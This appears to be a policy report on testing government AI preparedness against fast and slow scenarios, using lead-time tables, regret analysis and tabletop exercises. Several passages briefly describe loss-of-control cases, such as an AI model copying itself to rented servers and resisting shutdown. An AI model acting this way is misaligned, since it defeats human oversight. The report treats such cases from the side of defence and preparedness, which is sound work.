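| Fast and out of control | Grow much faster | Anyone, after a few months | Fast | Fails | Tense |

*Stall* is the slow case. It shows which preparations a government would regret paying for, and what it must do anyway as employers adopt existing AI. It should have two endings, one in which progress stays flat and one in which it jumps in 2031. The second ending tests whether the government can keep a small team and an up-to-date plan through four quiet years.

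*Trend* assumes that automated research only sustains the present pace of progress, which IFP thinks is possible. Without *Trend* as a baseline, an official couldn't tell whether a policy failed because progress accelerated or would have failed anyway.

The *fast and open* scenario puts the most pressure on ordinary services. Programmers lose their jobs while criminals get powerful tools, so the labour ministry and the cyber agency need money at the same time.

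The *Fast but unused* scenario differs only in its lower adoption of AI, which gives the retraining scheme more time but not the cyber agency. A government that ties its whole response to unemployment figures would discover its mistake by testing its plan against this scenario.

*Fast and locked away* combines good security with hostile relations, because rivalry is a likely reason for governments to guard AI so closely. The scenario is meant for countries without a leading laboratory, which would have to defend themselves with older systems and might not know how far behind they were. A country that hosts a leading laboratory should run the same scenario from its own position and decide what it would share and with whom.

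*Fast and out of control* tests whether the government can still act if it can't trust its own AI systems. It is otherwise the same as *Fast and open*, so comparing the two also shows which parts of the response depend on reliable AI.

The set has no fast scenario in which the US and China cooperate. A foreign ministry preparing for treaty talks would need to add one, but most departments' plans shouldn't depend on an agreement. The set also needs a fast scenario in which the period after AI takes over coding lasts longer. Lifland's median estimate for the time from that point to superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task) was two years, but he gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. A department could therefore expect superintelligence too soon even if it was right about the month-long project.

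## How is a policy tested against a fast scenario?

A government tests a policy by working out what would happen to it in each scenario, changing it where it fails, and testing it again. Much of this requires only a calendar and realistic estimates. Suppose a government starts two projects in December 2026. One is to set up a team that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, which will take 24 months. The other is a statute requiring companies to submit their models to that team before release, which will take 42 months.

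### The procedure, with dates

The analyst first writes down the policy's aim and a measure of failure. The aim has to be specific enough for people to tell when the policy has failed, and "Keep the public safe from AI" is too vague for that. A better aim for both projects is to be working by the time AI can reliably finish month-long software tasks, when it could presumably also do much of the work of a serious cyberattack. The measure of failure is then how many months late each project is.

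Next, the analyst lists what each project assumes. The team's plan assumes that specialists will accept public-sector pay and that companies will hand over their models voluntarily until the law requires it. The plan for the statute assumes that parliament will find time for the bill and that a definition of "advanced model" drafted in 2027 will still make sense in 2030.

The lead time should be based on how long similar projects took, since official schedules tend to leave out delays. It also helps to divide the lead time into stages. For example, the statute's 42 months might include 12 for consultation, 6 for drafting, 12 in parliament, and 12 for writing the detailed rules and preparing the regulator.

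The analyst can then test both projects against each scenario. The arrival dates below come from the growth curves for METR's time horizon. The recent trend gives April 2028, and the OECD's accelerating and constant paths give the other two dates.

| AI reliably finishes month-long projects | Testing team, ready December 2028 | Statute, in force June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2028 | 8 months late | 26 months late |
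| February 2029 | 2 months early | 16 months late |
| August 2030 | 20 months early | 2 months early |

Both projects are late even if the recent trend merely continues. If AI reaches this level in mid-2027, as a fast scenario should assume, the team is about a year and a half late and the statute is about three years late.

The analyst also has to record why each project fails, which reveals problems the table doesn't show. In the February 2029 scenario, the team is ready in time but has no legal powers for another 16 months, so until then it can test only what companies choose to give it. It is also ready only two months early. If both projects took 25% longer than planned, the team would be four months late in that scenario, and the statute would miss all three dates.

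The government then changes the projects and tests them again. To be ready by April 2028, each would need a lead time of 16 months. The team might be ready in 15 months if it borrowed staff from an existing agency. If officials drafted the bill during the consultation and wrote the detailed rules while parliament debated it, the statute would take 24 months instead of 42. That would be soon enough for February 2029 but eight months late for April 2028, so the government would need a stopgap, such as contracts that give the team access to the models. The changes also bring new assumptions. Parliament may amend the bill so heavily that officials have to rewrite the rules, and the agency that lends its staff will have fewer people for its own work.

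The analyst also has to test the revised projects against the slow scenarios, which need a different measure of failure. Counting the months a policy is late doesn't show the harm done by one that arrives three years before anyone needs it. To measure that harm, the analyst has to count the money spent and the products that companies delayed or withdrew.

### What the UK guidance adds

GO-Science recommends three exercises for officials who use its scenarios. One is backcasting, in which officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. If they include lead times, they can also work out the latest date a project could start. To be ready by April 2028, the government needed to start work on the statute in October 2024 and begin setting up the team in April 2026. Even to be ready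 by August 2030, it has to start work on the statute by February 2027.

Another exercise adds a shock to a scenario, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. One of GO-Science's examples is that safety checks agreed with the leading companies might fail because nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses. The testing team would then be unable to do its job even if it opened on time, and a table of dates would not show this problem.

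The remaining exercise is the stress test, in which officials judge a policy against all five scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing* (2024) is a worksheet for doing this in two hours and 25 minutes, including an hour for the testing. Each small group takes one scenario and classes each policy as robust, redundant or in need of modification. The facilitator reminds the groups not to change their scenario to make a policy work better.

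The accompanying grid, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (Government Office for Science, 2024), uses the label "will not work" instead of "redundant". Officials should keep both labels, because each needs a different response. A large retraining scheme might be redundant in Slow Burn, and the ministry could save the money. In Take-Off, the scheme might not work, and the ministry would have to find another way to help the same people.

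Neither document has a place for dates, so a group that compares the statute with the world of 2030 could mark it robust because it is in force from June, even though AI in Take-Off outperforms experts from 2029. Officials may also judge their own policies too leniently. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which recommends the same technique, warns of confirmation bias and suggests asking what might make the policy fail. It would probably help if someone who didn't write the policy asked that question.

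### The health department's version

GO-Science encourages departments to adapt the scenarios, and gives the health department's work as an example. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, arguing that the important questions for health and social care were how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI and whether the UK would benefit. It kept the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and extended each further into the future. It then examined the effects on patients, staff, the health and care systems, and equity. To check whether the results were credible, it interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry.

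The choice is easier to defend than dropping the fast scenarios, and it let the department study three futures in detail. But it hides the risk in any plan that depends on AI working well. In Slow Burn, public opposition keeps AI out of some sensitive uses, including in healthcare, and few health workers lose their jobs. A hospital plan that relied on AI to cover unfilled posts could fail in that scenario, and testing the plan against the department's three scenarios wouldn't reveal the problem.

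When the department dropped Open Frontier, it lost that scenario's cyberattacks as well as its slow progress. Criminals carry out these attacks with cheap, freely available models, and hospitals are an obvious target. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have good security, and the danger in Take-Off comes mainly from the leading AI system itself. A department that wants to assume fast progress could still test against these attacks by adding them to a fast scenario.

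Assuming that advanced AI already exists also leaves out the question of when it arrives. A hospital trust that needs four years to replace its computer systems may be ready if advanced AI arrives in 2031 but unprepared if it arrives in 2028.

### Searching thousands of futures

A handful of scenarios can easily miss the combination of events that would make a policy fail. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe Robust Decision Making, a method they developed at RAND. It uses hundreds to millions of computed futures to look for a policy that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of them, even if another policy would do better in the most likely one.

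The analysts sort the problem into four lists. Levers are the actions a government could take, and uncertainties are the factors outside its control. Measures are the standards different people would use to judge the outcome. Relationships are the equations that connect the other three. A computer picks values for the uncertainties, applies a policy, calculates the outcome and repeats this many times. It then searches for the futures in which the policy does badly, and the analysts look for what those futures have in common. They revise the policy and run the search again.

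Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No strategy that fixed its level of effort in advance did well across the range of futures. The successful strategy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted its policies every year to meet them, within a limit on cost. RAND colleagues playing the part of interested groups then invented surprises, which the analysts added to the model. The analysts ended by describing the few futures in which the strategy still failed, so that decision-makers would know what risks they were taking. The study was only a demonstration and lacked the detail and public involvement that a real decision would need.

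*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using this approach for AI with existing software such as the EMA Workbench. The main thing to build is a scenario generator, a model that turns assumptions about AI into outcomes. For the testing team and the statute, a very simple one will do. In April 2026 the best measured 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours, so month-long projects were 5.75 doublings away. If each doubling takes *D* months, AI gets there after 5.75 × *D* months. The team is ready 32 months after April 2026, so it is in time only if

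*D* > 32 / 5.75 ≈ 5.6 months

The statute comes into force after 50 months, so it would be in time only if the doubling time were longer than 8.7 months. The average since 2019 is seven months, so the statute would be late even if AI progress slowed to its long-run pace.

Another uncertainty is how far AI's performance on real work lags behind its performance on METR's tasks. Naam's comparison with the AI companies' own research suggested a gap of about five doublings. The table gives the doubling time above which each project finishes in time, with and without that gap.

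| | Testing team | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Real work matches METR's tasks | 5.6 months | 8.7 months |
| Real work lags by five doublings | 3.0 months | 4.7 months |

The recent doubling time is about 4.2 months. At that rate, the team is ready in time if real work lags by roughly two doublings or more, while the statute needs a lag of about six. Knowing these thresholds is much more useful than knowing that the team passes in two scenarios out of three, because a government can pay for research on the size of this gap. The gap is probably small for cyberattacks, so the team would be late for the danger it was mainly set up to deal with.

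A serious scenario generator would add faster or slower growth over time, the delay before companies release their models, the speed of adoption, and overruns in the government's own projects. These are easy to express as ranges of numbers. Modelling how AI progress leads to harm is much harder, because nobody has a well-tested equation linking an AI system's time horizon to the number of hospitals attacked or programmers out of work. Until someone does, it is safer to measure failure in months than in jobs or pounds.

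The share of computed futures in which a policy fails depends on the ranges the analysts chose, so failing in 30% of them doesn't mean the policy has a 30% chance of failing. The computer can also combine only the factors the analysts gave it, which is why Lempert and colleagues had people add the surprises.

### Writing and acting out the future

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a policy for advanced AI should write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The writer repeatedly asks what happens next and whether each government or company is acting in its own interests. This can expose weaknesses that appear only when someone has to describe what everyone would do. Failing to write such a scenario is a bad sign, but succeeding shows only that the policy meets a minimum standard.

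The AI Futures Project found a lead-time problem in its own plan by writing a scenario, without calculating any dates. It wanted the US and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While writing, the team realised that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, much of which didn't exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology.

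It also uses this approach to criticise retraining schemes. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved into new kinds of jobs, but AI that can do all knowledge work might soon do those new jobs too. That doesn't rule out every scheme, since robots still lag and people may prefer a human carer or teacher. But to write the scenario, a labour ministry would have to name the jobs, count them, and say how long they would last.

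A written scenario can be so convincing that people fixate on it, which the AI Futures Project considers perhaps the biggest risk of the method. The writer also controls every character and can make them cooperate. One reader objected that real leaders act out of pride or on a whim, so a story could mislead even if all its characters follow their interests.

A tabletop exercise partly addresses this by having different people play the characters and discuss what they would do as a crisis unfolds. RAND has run the largest series, called "Day After AGI". Girven, a RAND researcher, reported 52 sessions using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 players. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

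Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran a simulated crisis four times with players acting as the senior members of the US National Security Council. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, had 119 participants, including senior officials, respond to a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus.

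*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted an aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. A 42-month statute would be of little use to officials in that position, so a government should decide before a crisis which procedures it is willing to shorten and who has to approve shortening them.

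Canada held a broader exercise on 26 March 2025, when about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures they discussed. In one, AI stalls. In another, it becomes more capable but leaves society vulnerable. In the other three, it becomes superintelligent and is controlled by several rivals, one actor or nobody. The main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

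That conclusion was partly predetermined, because the organisers had chosen scenarios to highlight neglected dangers and sent participants a background paper beforehand. The workshop also produced broad recommendations, such as arms-control agreements and stronger cyber defences, but did not test whether a particular plan would be ready in time. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the findings preliminary. They published their report in 2026, at least nine months after the meeting, while warning that AGI might be only one or two years away.

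There is little evidence that exercises like these change what governments do. The published findings mostly cover what participants said or recommended, and people who agree to spend a day on superintelligence may already take it seriously. GO-Science reports wide use of its scenarios across government, but a department can hold a workshop without changing its plans.

One small study measured whether discussion changed people's minds. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a US government project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold, then discussed their estimates and revised them. Discussion mostly didn't move participants far from their first estimates, which explained 90% of the variation in their final ones. An exercise that puts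 officials through a crisis might affect them more than a discussion of probabilities, but this would need to be checked. A department could do that with little effort by recording its budget, start dates and lead times before the exercise and comparing them with the same figures six months later.

### A test that cost money to fail

The US bank stress test of 2009 is a better model for a test meant to change decisions. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, called it the first such test that US regulators had run across the largest banks at once. The country was in a deep recession, and the public had lost confidence in the banks partly because nobody knew how large their losses would be.

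The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) sets out the design of a stress test. Regulators tested all 19 American bank groups with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's total. Each group estimated its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under two scenarios, one based on the average professional forecast and a "more adverse" one with a longer, deeper recession. More than 150 supervisors, analysts and economists challenged these figures and made their own estimates.

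To pass, a bank still had to have common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, worth more than 4% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of the two bad years. It also had to meet a broader capital requirement. The results appeared that May in a companion paper, also called *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). In the adverse scenario, the 19 banks stood to lose about $600 billion, and ten of them fell short by a combined $185 billion. Asset sales, restructuring and better income since the end of 2008 had already reduced that shortfall to $75 billion.

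The regulators published results for every bank by name. Banks that fell short had 30 days to produce a plan and about six months to carry it out, and the Treasury offered capital to those that needed it. The Federal Reserve later reported that almost all the banks that fell short had raised enough from private investors, and credited the Treasury's support, the severity of the test and the publication of the results. The Federal Reserve was judging its own programme, but the money the banks raised is much firmer evidence that a test changed decisions than anything from the AI exercises.

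A government could copy much of this for AI. Instead of a capital shortfall, each department would report how many months late its policies would be in a scenario someone else had chosen. The government would publish the results, set a deadline for closing the gap, and fund departments that couldn't close it from their own budgets. Agreeing on a pass mark would be harder than it was for banks, because bank regulators had loan records and decades of loss rates to work from.

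The 2009 test also shows how quickly a severe scenario can become too mild. The regulators said theirs was not a worst case. Based on forecasters' past errors, they estimated a roughly 10% chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as in the adverse scenario. The actual figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by industry, class of worker, and sex*.

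| US unemployment, annual average | Baseline scenario | More adverse scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| 2010 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 9.6% |

Unemployment in 2009 was therefore worse than in the adverse scenario. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment in December 2010* (2011) shows that the monthly rate reached 8.9% in April, two months after the regulators set the scenario. The regulators acknowledged in April that the outlook had worsened but kept the original figures, noting that the scenario for 2010 was still harsher than the latest forecasts.

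The mistake about 2009 did little damage, because the banks needed enough capital for both years together. Unemployment averaged about 9.5% over the two years, just below the scenario's 9.6%, and many of the expected losses depended on house prices. Averaging over two years doesn't help a testing team that opens eight months late, because slower progress the next year can't undo an attack that has already happened. A government using this kind of test for AI should therefore choose a fast scenario further from the consensus than the one the bank regulators used. It should also check the dates against the latest measurements on the day of the test.

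## What should a government prepare when it cannot know the pace?

A stress test usually finds more weaknesses than a government can afford to fix, so officials must choose which preparations come first. They normally rank dangers by likelihood and damage. For AI, the likelihoods depend on how fast the technology advances, so a ranking made for one speed can be badly wrong at another. A government can instead look for preparations that would help at several speeds, then work out how much it would lose if it guessed the speed wrong.

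### How the UK ranks its dangers

The UK ranks the risks it faces in the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document with a public version called the National Risk Register. For each risk, a department describes a "reasonable worst case", meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. It then scores that version from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact.

Two rules used to keep many emerging risks out of the government's risk assessment. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told a House of Lords committee that the assessment ignored emerging risks more than two years away and anything rarer than once in 100,000 years. Officials had shortened the outlook from five years to two in 2019. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the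 same committee: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

The two-year limit now applies only to malicious threats such as terrorism and cyberattack. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 register, sets a five-year limit for accidents and natural hazards. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps both periods, on the grounds that malicious threats change much faster.

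That is a good reason to distrust a five-year estimate of cyberattacks, but governments still need to plan more than two years ahead because defences take just as long to build. The statute on model testing, which takes 42 months, would arrive a year and a half after the assessment's two-year period ends. The shorter outlook also applies to criminals, who are likely to be the first to use new AI.

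The probability floor probably matters less for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. That is about 2% a year, or 2,000 times the old floor. On the register's scales, a danger with that likelihood and a catastrophic impact would sit beside a new pandemic.

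Those estimates are too rough to use for ranking. The survey counted either a $100 billion loss or a million deaths as catastrophic. If the 18 risks were independent, the figures would also imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2031. The risks surely overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

### A good probability and the wrong pandemic

The UK's failed influenza plan was based on a fairly good estimate of how likely a pandemic was. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes a briefing that put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, which is about 14% over five years. The 2026 register gives a pandemic caused by an unknown disease a 5 to 25% chance over the same period.

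The risk assessments described the emergency wrongly. Between 2014 and 2019, they included only two worst cases for infectious disease: an influenza pandemic that killed 750,000 people or more, and a new disease of some other kind that killed at most 1,000. Neither matched COVID-19, which was not influenza and had a death toll between the two.

The influenza plan also aimed to cope with mass illness rather than prevent it, so officials gave too little thought to testing, tracing and isolating people. The scenario for other diseases assumed contact tracing, but for an outbreak of thousands, not millions. The risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national plan for SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but the Inquiry is not satisfied that such a plan ever existed.

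Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible, said that it didn't have the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. A small AI team would face the same constraint. But the Inquiry concluded that officials could have foreseen a pandemic caused by another coronavirus, and it recommended using a wider range of scenarios. A government could repeat the error with AI if it prepared only for criminals using a free model in 2029 and had no way to respond when a company lost control of its own system in 2027.

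### Checking what the government can do

The UK also runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which examines what the government can do in a crisis. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that this year's assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the assessment to find its weak points.

This approach suits an uncertain pace because different emergencies often need the same response. The Cabinet Office plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties and disruption to essential services. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better protected against an AI-assisted cyberattack, a faulty software update and a power cut. That preparation will be of some use whether AI progress speeds up or stalls.

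Preparing for a particular danger can make a country less able to handle others. Tim Watson, a cybersecurity professor, warned of this in evidence quoted in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. He thought governments should list specific dangers but also build general resilience.

General resilience won't cover everything an AI emergency might need. A flood exercise won't show whether the government could find an AI system running on rented servers in another country, or order the owner to shut it down. The National Capabilities Assessment still tests preparations against reasonable worst cases. The UK treats AI as a "chronic" risk, one that does gradual harm, rather than as an emergency in its own right, but departments must consider how AI affects other emergencies, for instance by making cyberattacks faster.

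The UK government also updates its separate study of chronic risks slowly. It published the *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025 and promised a new edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. At the recent doubling time, AI's time horizon would grow about two-thousandfold over those four years. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses acute risks, including whether to use several scenarios for each, but it won't apply the lessons until 2027.

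### Planning around response capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to base planning for AI emergencies on response capabilities. Governments would choose scenarios systematically, list the capabilities that might help, and rate each one in each scenario.

Other work has usually started from scenarios chosen by hand. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested the US government against three: an AI system that escapes control, the foreign theft of a powerful model, and a public model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Its recommendations included hotlines, inspectors inside AI companies and regular drills. Three scenarios are enough to find some gaps in preparedness, but not to show which gaps matter most. The choice of scenarios can also distort the result. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of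 emergency capabilities concerned terrorism, which skewed the whole list.

Their own scenarios cover four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they pick three two-way distinctions and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, they ask whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. One combination could be a planned attack by a state agency whose officers approve each step. The opposite combination could be an accidental outage caused by widely available agents acting on their own.

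A response capability is an action applied to a target, for example "contain" applied to "deployed AI systems". Naming both is more useful than stating a broad aim such as "manage AI risk", because an official can then ask who would do it and under what law. The full list has 65 capabilities.

Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions about a capability: whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without preparing, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

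Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented servers, and the government wants to cut off its computing power. A rater might give this action an effectiveness score of 3, judging that the scenario clearly calls for it, that nothing else would work, and that it would end the crisis. Other customers of the same data centre would temporarily lose service, so the rater might score side effects at 2. If no law lets the government order a shutdown, it can't improvise that power during the crisis and has to prepare it beforehand.

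A government then applies one of five decision rules to the ratings. Each rule measures the share of scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Rule | Conditions a response capability must meet | Would the shutdown count? |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Helps at least partly, without severe side effects | Yes |
| Decisive only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects | Yes |
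| Do no harm | Helps at least partly, and costs only money and effort | No |
| No substitute | Helps at least partly, and the response fails without it | Yes |
| Worst case | Has no substitute in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence | Only if this scenario does |

Mengesha and colleagues can apply these rules without knowing how likely any scenario is, but they have to judge how fast each crisis would unfold, because that determines whether a government could improvise a response.

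### What the pilot found

The pilot rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the researchers did the rating themselves, so the results are far too limited to base a budget on.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came first under nearly every rule. They would help in most emergencies but would rarely end one. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems scored highest, at 32%. A government that prepared only the most widely useful capabilities could therefore coordinate well during a crisis but have no means of stopping it.

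The need for preparation also varied by threat. In 62% of the pairings of a capability with a loss-of-control scenario, the raters saw a need that a government couldn't meet by improvising. The figure was 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do more. Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so preparing only half of them might achieve very little.

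Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays similar under different rules, governments could act before they agree on how much risk to accept. But we should expect similar rankings because the rules overlap so much. Any capability that meets the decisive-only or do-no-harm conditions in a scenario also meets the no-regret ones, and anything that counts under the worst-case rule has no substitute by definition. A rule that compared benefits with budgets might produce a different ranking.

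A no-regret action should be worth its cost in every scenario considered. None of the five rules checks this, and the scale for side effects gives the best score to anything that costs "only" money and effort, even if it costs billions. The no-regret label is therefore weaker than it sounds, because the pilot's rule only shows how often a capability would help.

The difference matters most if AI progress slows. The researchers compared their scenarios with GO-Science's five futures and found that every scenario fitted at least two, which they take as evidence that preparing would be worthwhile. But only about 14% of the scenarios fitted Slow Burn, so in that future a government could spend heavily on containment and seldom need it.

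The scenarios don't distinguish between fast and slow AI progress. The closest distinction is whether AI has begun to improve itself, which applies only to the loss-of-control scenarios. A version for testing timelines could add a fast and a slow variant of each scenario, but that would double the number of ratings. The full set already requires more than 1,800 pairings of a capability with a scenario, each with up to five judgements from several experts. The method also doesn't measure what any real government can do now, or specify when a government should invest in each capability.

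Coordination is still a sensible place to begin, mainly because it requires few resources. A government can decide which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check that officials know whom to call at the AI companies and in allied countries. It should prepare containment at the same time, because drafting shutdown powers and agreeing procedures with data-centre owners will take far longer than choosing lead institutions.

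### What a wrong guess would cost

A government can account for costs with a regret table. Regret is how much more a choice costs in a given future than the best available choice would have. Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. It could wait, or it could prepare in stages by drafting the law, training a small team and signing contracts that let it expand quickly. It could also start a crash programme to rebuild every hospital's defences at once.

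The costs below are invented. They include both spending and damage, in any unit.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Prepare in stages | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 20 | 15 |

The best choices cost 0, 8 and 15 in the three futures. Subtracting those figures from each column gives the regrets.

| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
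|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 85 | 85 |
| Prepare in stages | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 12 | 0 | 30 |

Preparing in stages has the smallest worst-case regret, so a cautious government would choose it without estimating any probabilities. It still does poorly if progress is fast, costing 25 more than the crash programme. No choice in the table is best in every future, so none is a no-regret action in the strict sense.

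A government that is willing to think about probabilities can find out how much they matter. Leave out the middle column and let *p* be the chance of fast progress. The expected costs are then:

- waiting: 100*p*
- staged preparation: 5(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 5 + 35*p*
- crash programme: 30(1 − *p*) + 15*p* = 30 − 15*p*

If *p* is the chance of fast progress, staged preparation beats waiting when 100*p* is greater than 5 + 35*p*, or when *p* is above 1/13. The crash programme beats staged preparation when 30 − 15*p* is less than 5 + 35*p*, or when *p* is above 1/2. Officials can use these results without agreeing on the exact value of *p*, as long as they agree on which range it falls in.

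A figure below 1 in 13 would be hard to defend, given METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up. A figure above 1 in 2 is much easier to dispute, because slow adoption, expensive experiments or a shortage of computing power could hold progress back.

These ranges are only as reliable as the cost figures behind them. If waiting cost 60 under fast progress instead of 100, staged preparation would be better than waiting only if the probability of fast progress were above 1 in 5. If staged preparation cost 50 under fast progress instead of 40, its largest regret would be 35, and the crash programme would become the cautious choice.

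The regret rule can also change its choice when a plan that nobody would choose is added to the list. Suppose someone proposes an even bigger programme that costs 60, 50 and 5 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody would choose it. But it lowers the best cost under fast progress from 15 to 5, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation to 35, while the crash programme's stays at 30. The government would then switch from staged preparation to the crash programme. Officials should therefore settle the list of realistic options first, and be suspicious of extravagant proposals that appear late.

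### The case against planning for speed

The best-known sceptics of sudden change are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed the economy over decades. An invention has to become a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect society to change more slowly than AI improves.

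The mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 are consistent with this view, because an AI system can prove a theorem without a hospital or a bank changing anything. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, since attackers face fewer of these obstacles, and for AI research, since a company can use its latest system internally as soon as it works. *AI 2027* relies on this internal use. In that scenario, slow adoption elsewhere would protect many jobs but wouldn't prevent the company from building much more powerful systems.

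Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which includes measures that would help however AI develops. They object to preventing misuse by keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because everyone would then depend on those few developers. The relevant disagreement is therefore more about restrictive powers than about whether to prepare, since they could support much of the staged hospital plan while opposing a law that limits access to models.

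*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, lists points on which the two sides agree. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, produced it with three of the *AI 2027* writers, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. Both sides accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it came soon. They also agreed that governments should improve their ability to track what AI companies are doing. A government could start with this monitoring, which is useful under either view and costs little compared with a crash programme.

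Another objection is that false alarms can make governments complacent. The 2009 swine flu pandemic turned out to be mild, and the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports the Inquiry's finding that this "lulled" the country into a false sense of security. The next pandemic plan, two years later, assumed that the disease would spread and have mild effects. If a predicted AI emergency never came, officials could likewise expect the next one to be harmless.

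Staged preparation makes this less likely. A minister who asks for a small team and a draft law can explain that the government is paying for the option to move quickly, just as it pays for fire stations in years with few fires, without telling the public that disaster will strike in 2027. That explanation would be much less convincing for a programme that had already rebuilt every hospital's computer systems.

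Spending on future dangers may also leave less money for dealing with harms that AI is already causing. The Cabinet Office mentions deepfakes that divide communities and a sharp rise in serious cyberattacks on supply chains. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately cover only extreme threats, so unemployment has no category of its own in their scenarios. A labour ministry could not use their ranking to assess its retraining scheme without adapting it.

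Some preparations address both kinds of harm, and the government should usually fund these first. Better hospital defences would stop some of today's attacks, while a procedure for recapturing an escaped AI system may never be of any use. But the government can't drop the recapture procedure for that reason alone, because some of the worst scenarios in the pilot had no other remedy. It should weigh the procedure against other preparations by how bad those scenarios would be and how much preparing for them would cost.

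Planning for fast AI progress could speed it up. If a government announces that superhuman AI may arrive next year, a rival may decide to build it first. Players who wanted an aggressive response in RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise reasoned similarly. The risk depends on what the government prepares. A national project to build advanced AI would probably alarm a rival, but hospital backups and a testing team shouldn't. An agreement on whom to call in a crisis could make both countries safer. Joint action with other countries also ranked near the top in the pilot.

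### Should scenarios have probabilities?

GO-Science and the OECD have some good reasons for leaving out probabilities. A probability can look more certain than it is, and planners may then stop preparing for anything with a low one. The Covid-19 Inquiry wanted officials to give likelihood less weight, because unlikely events can still have enormous effects. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no comparable past events or accepted theory to work from.

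But Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios becomes the weighting. Their own ranking, for example, uses about the same number of scenarios for each of four threats, so a response capability that helps only against cyberattacks can score no more than about a quarter, even if cyberattacks are by far the most likely emergency.

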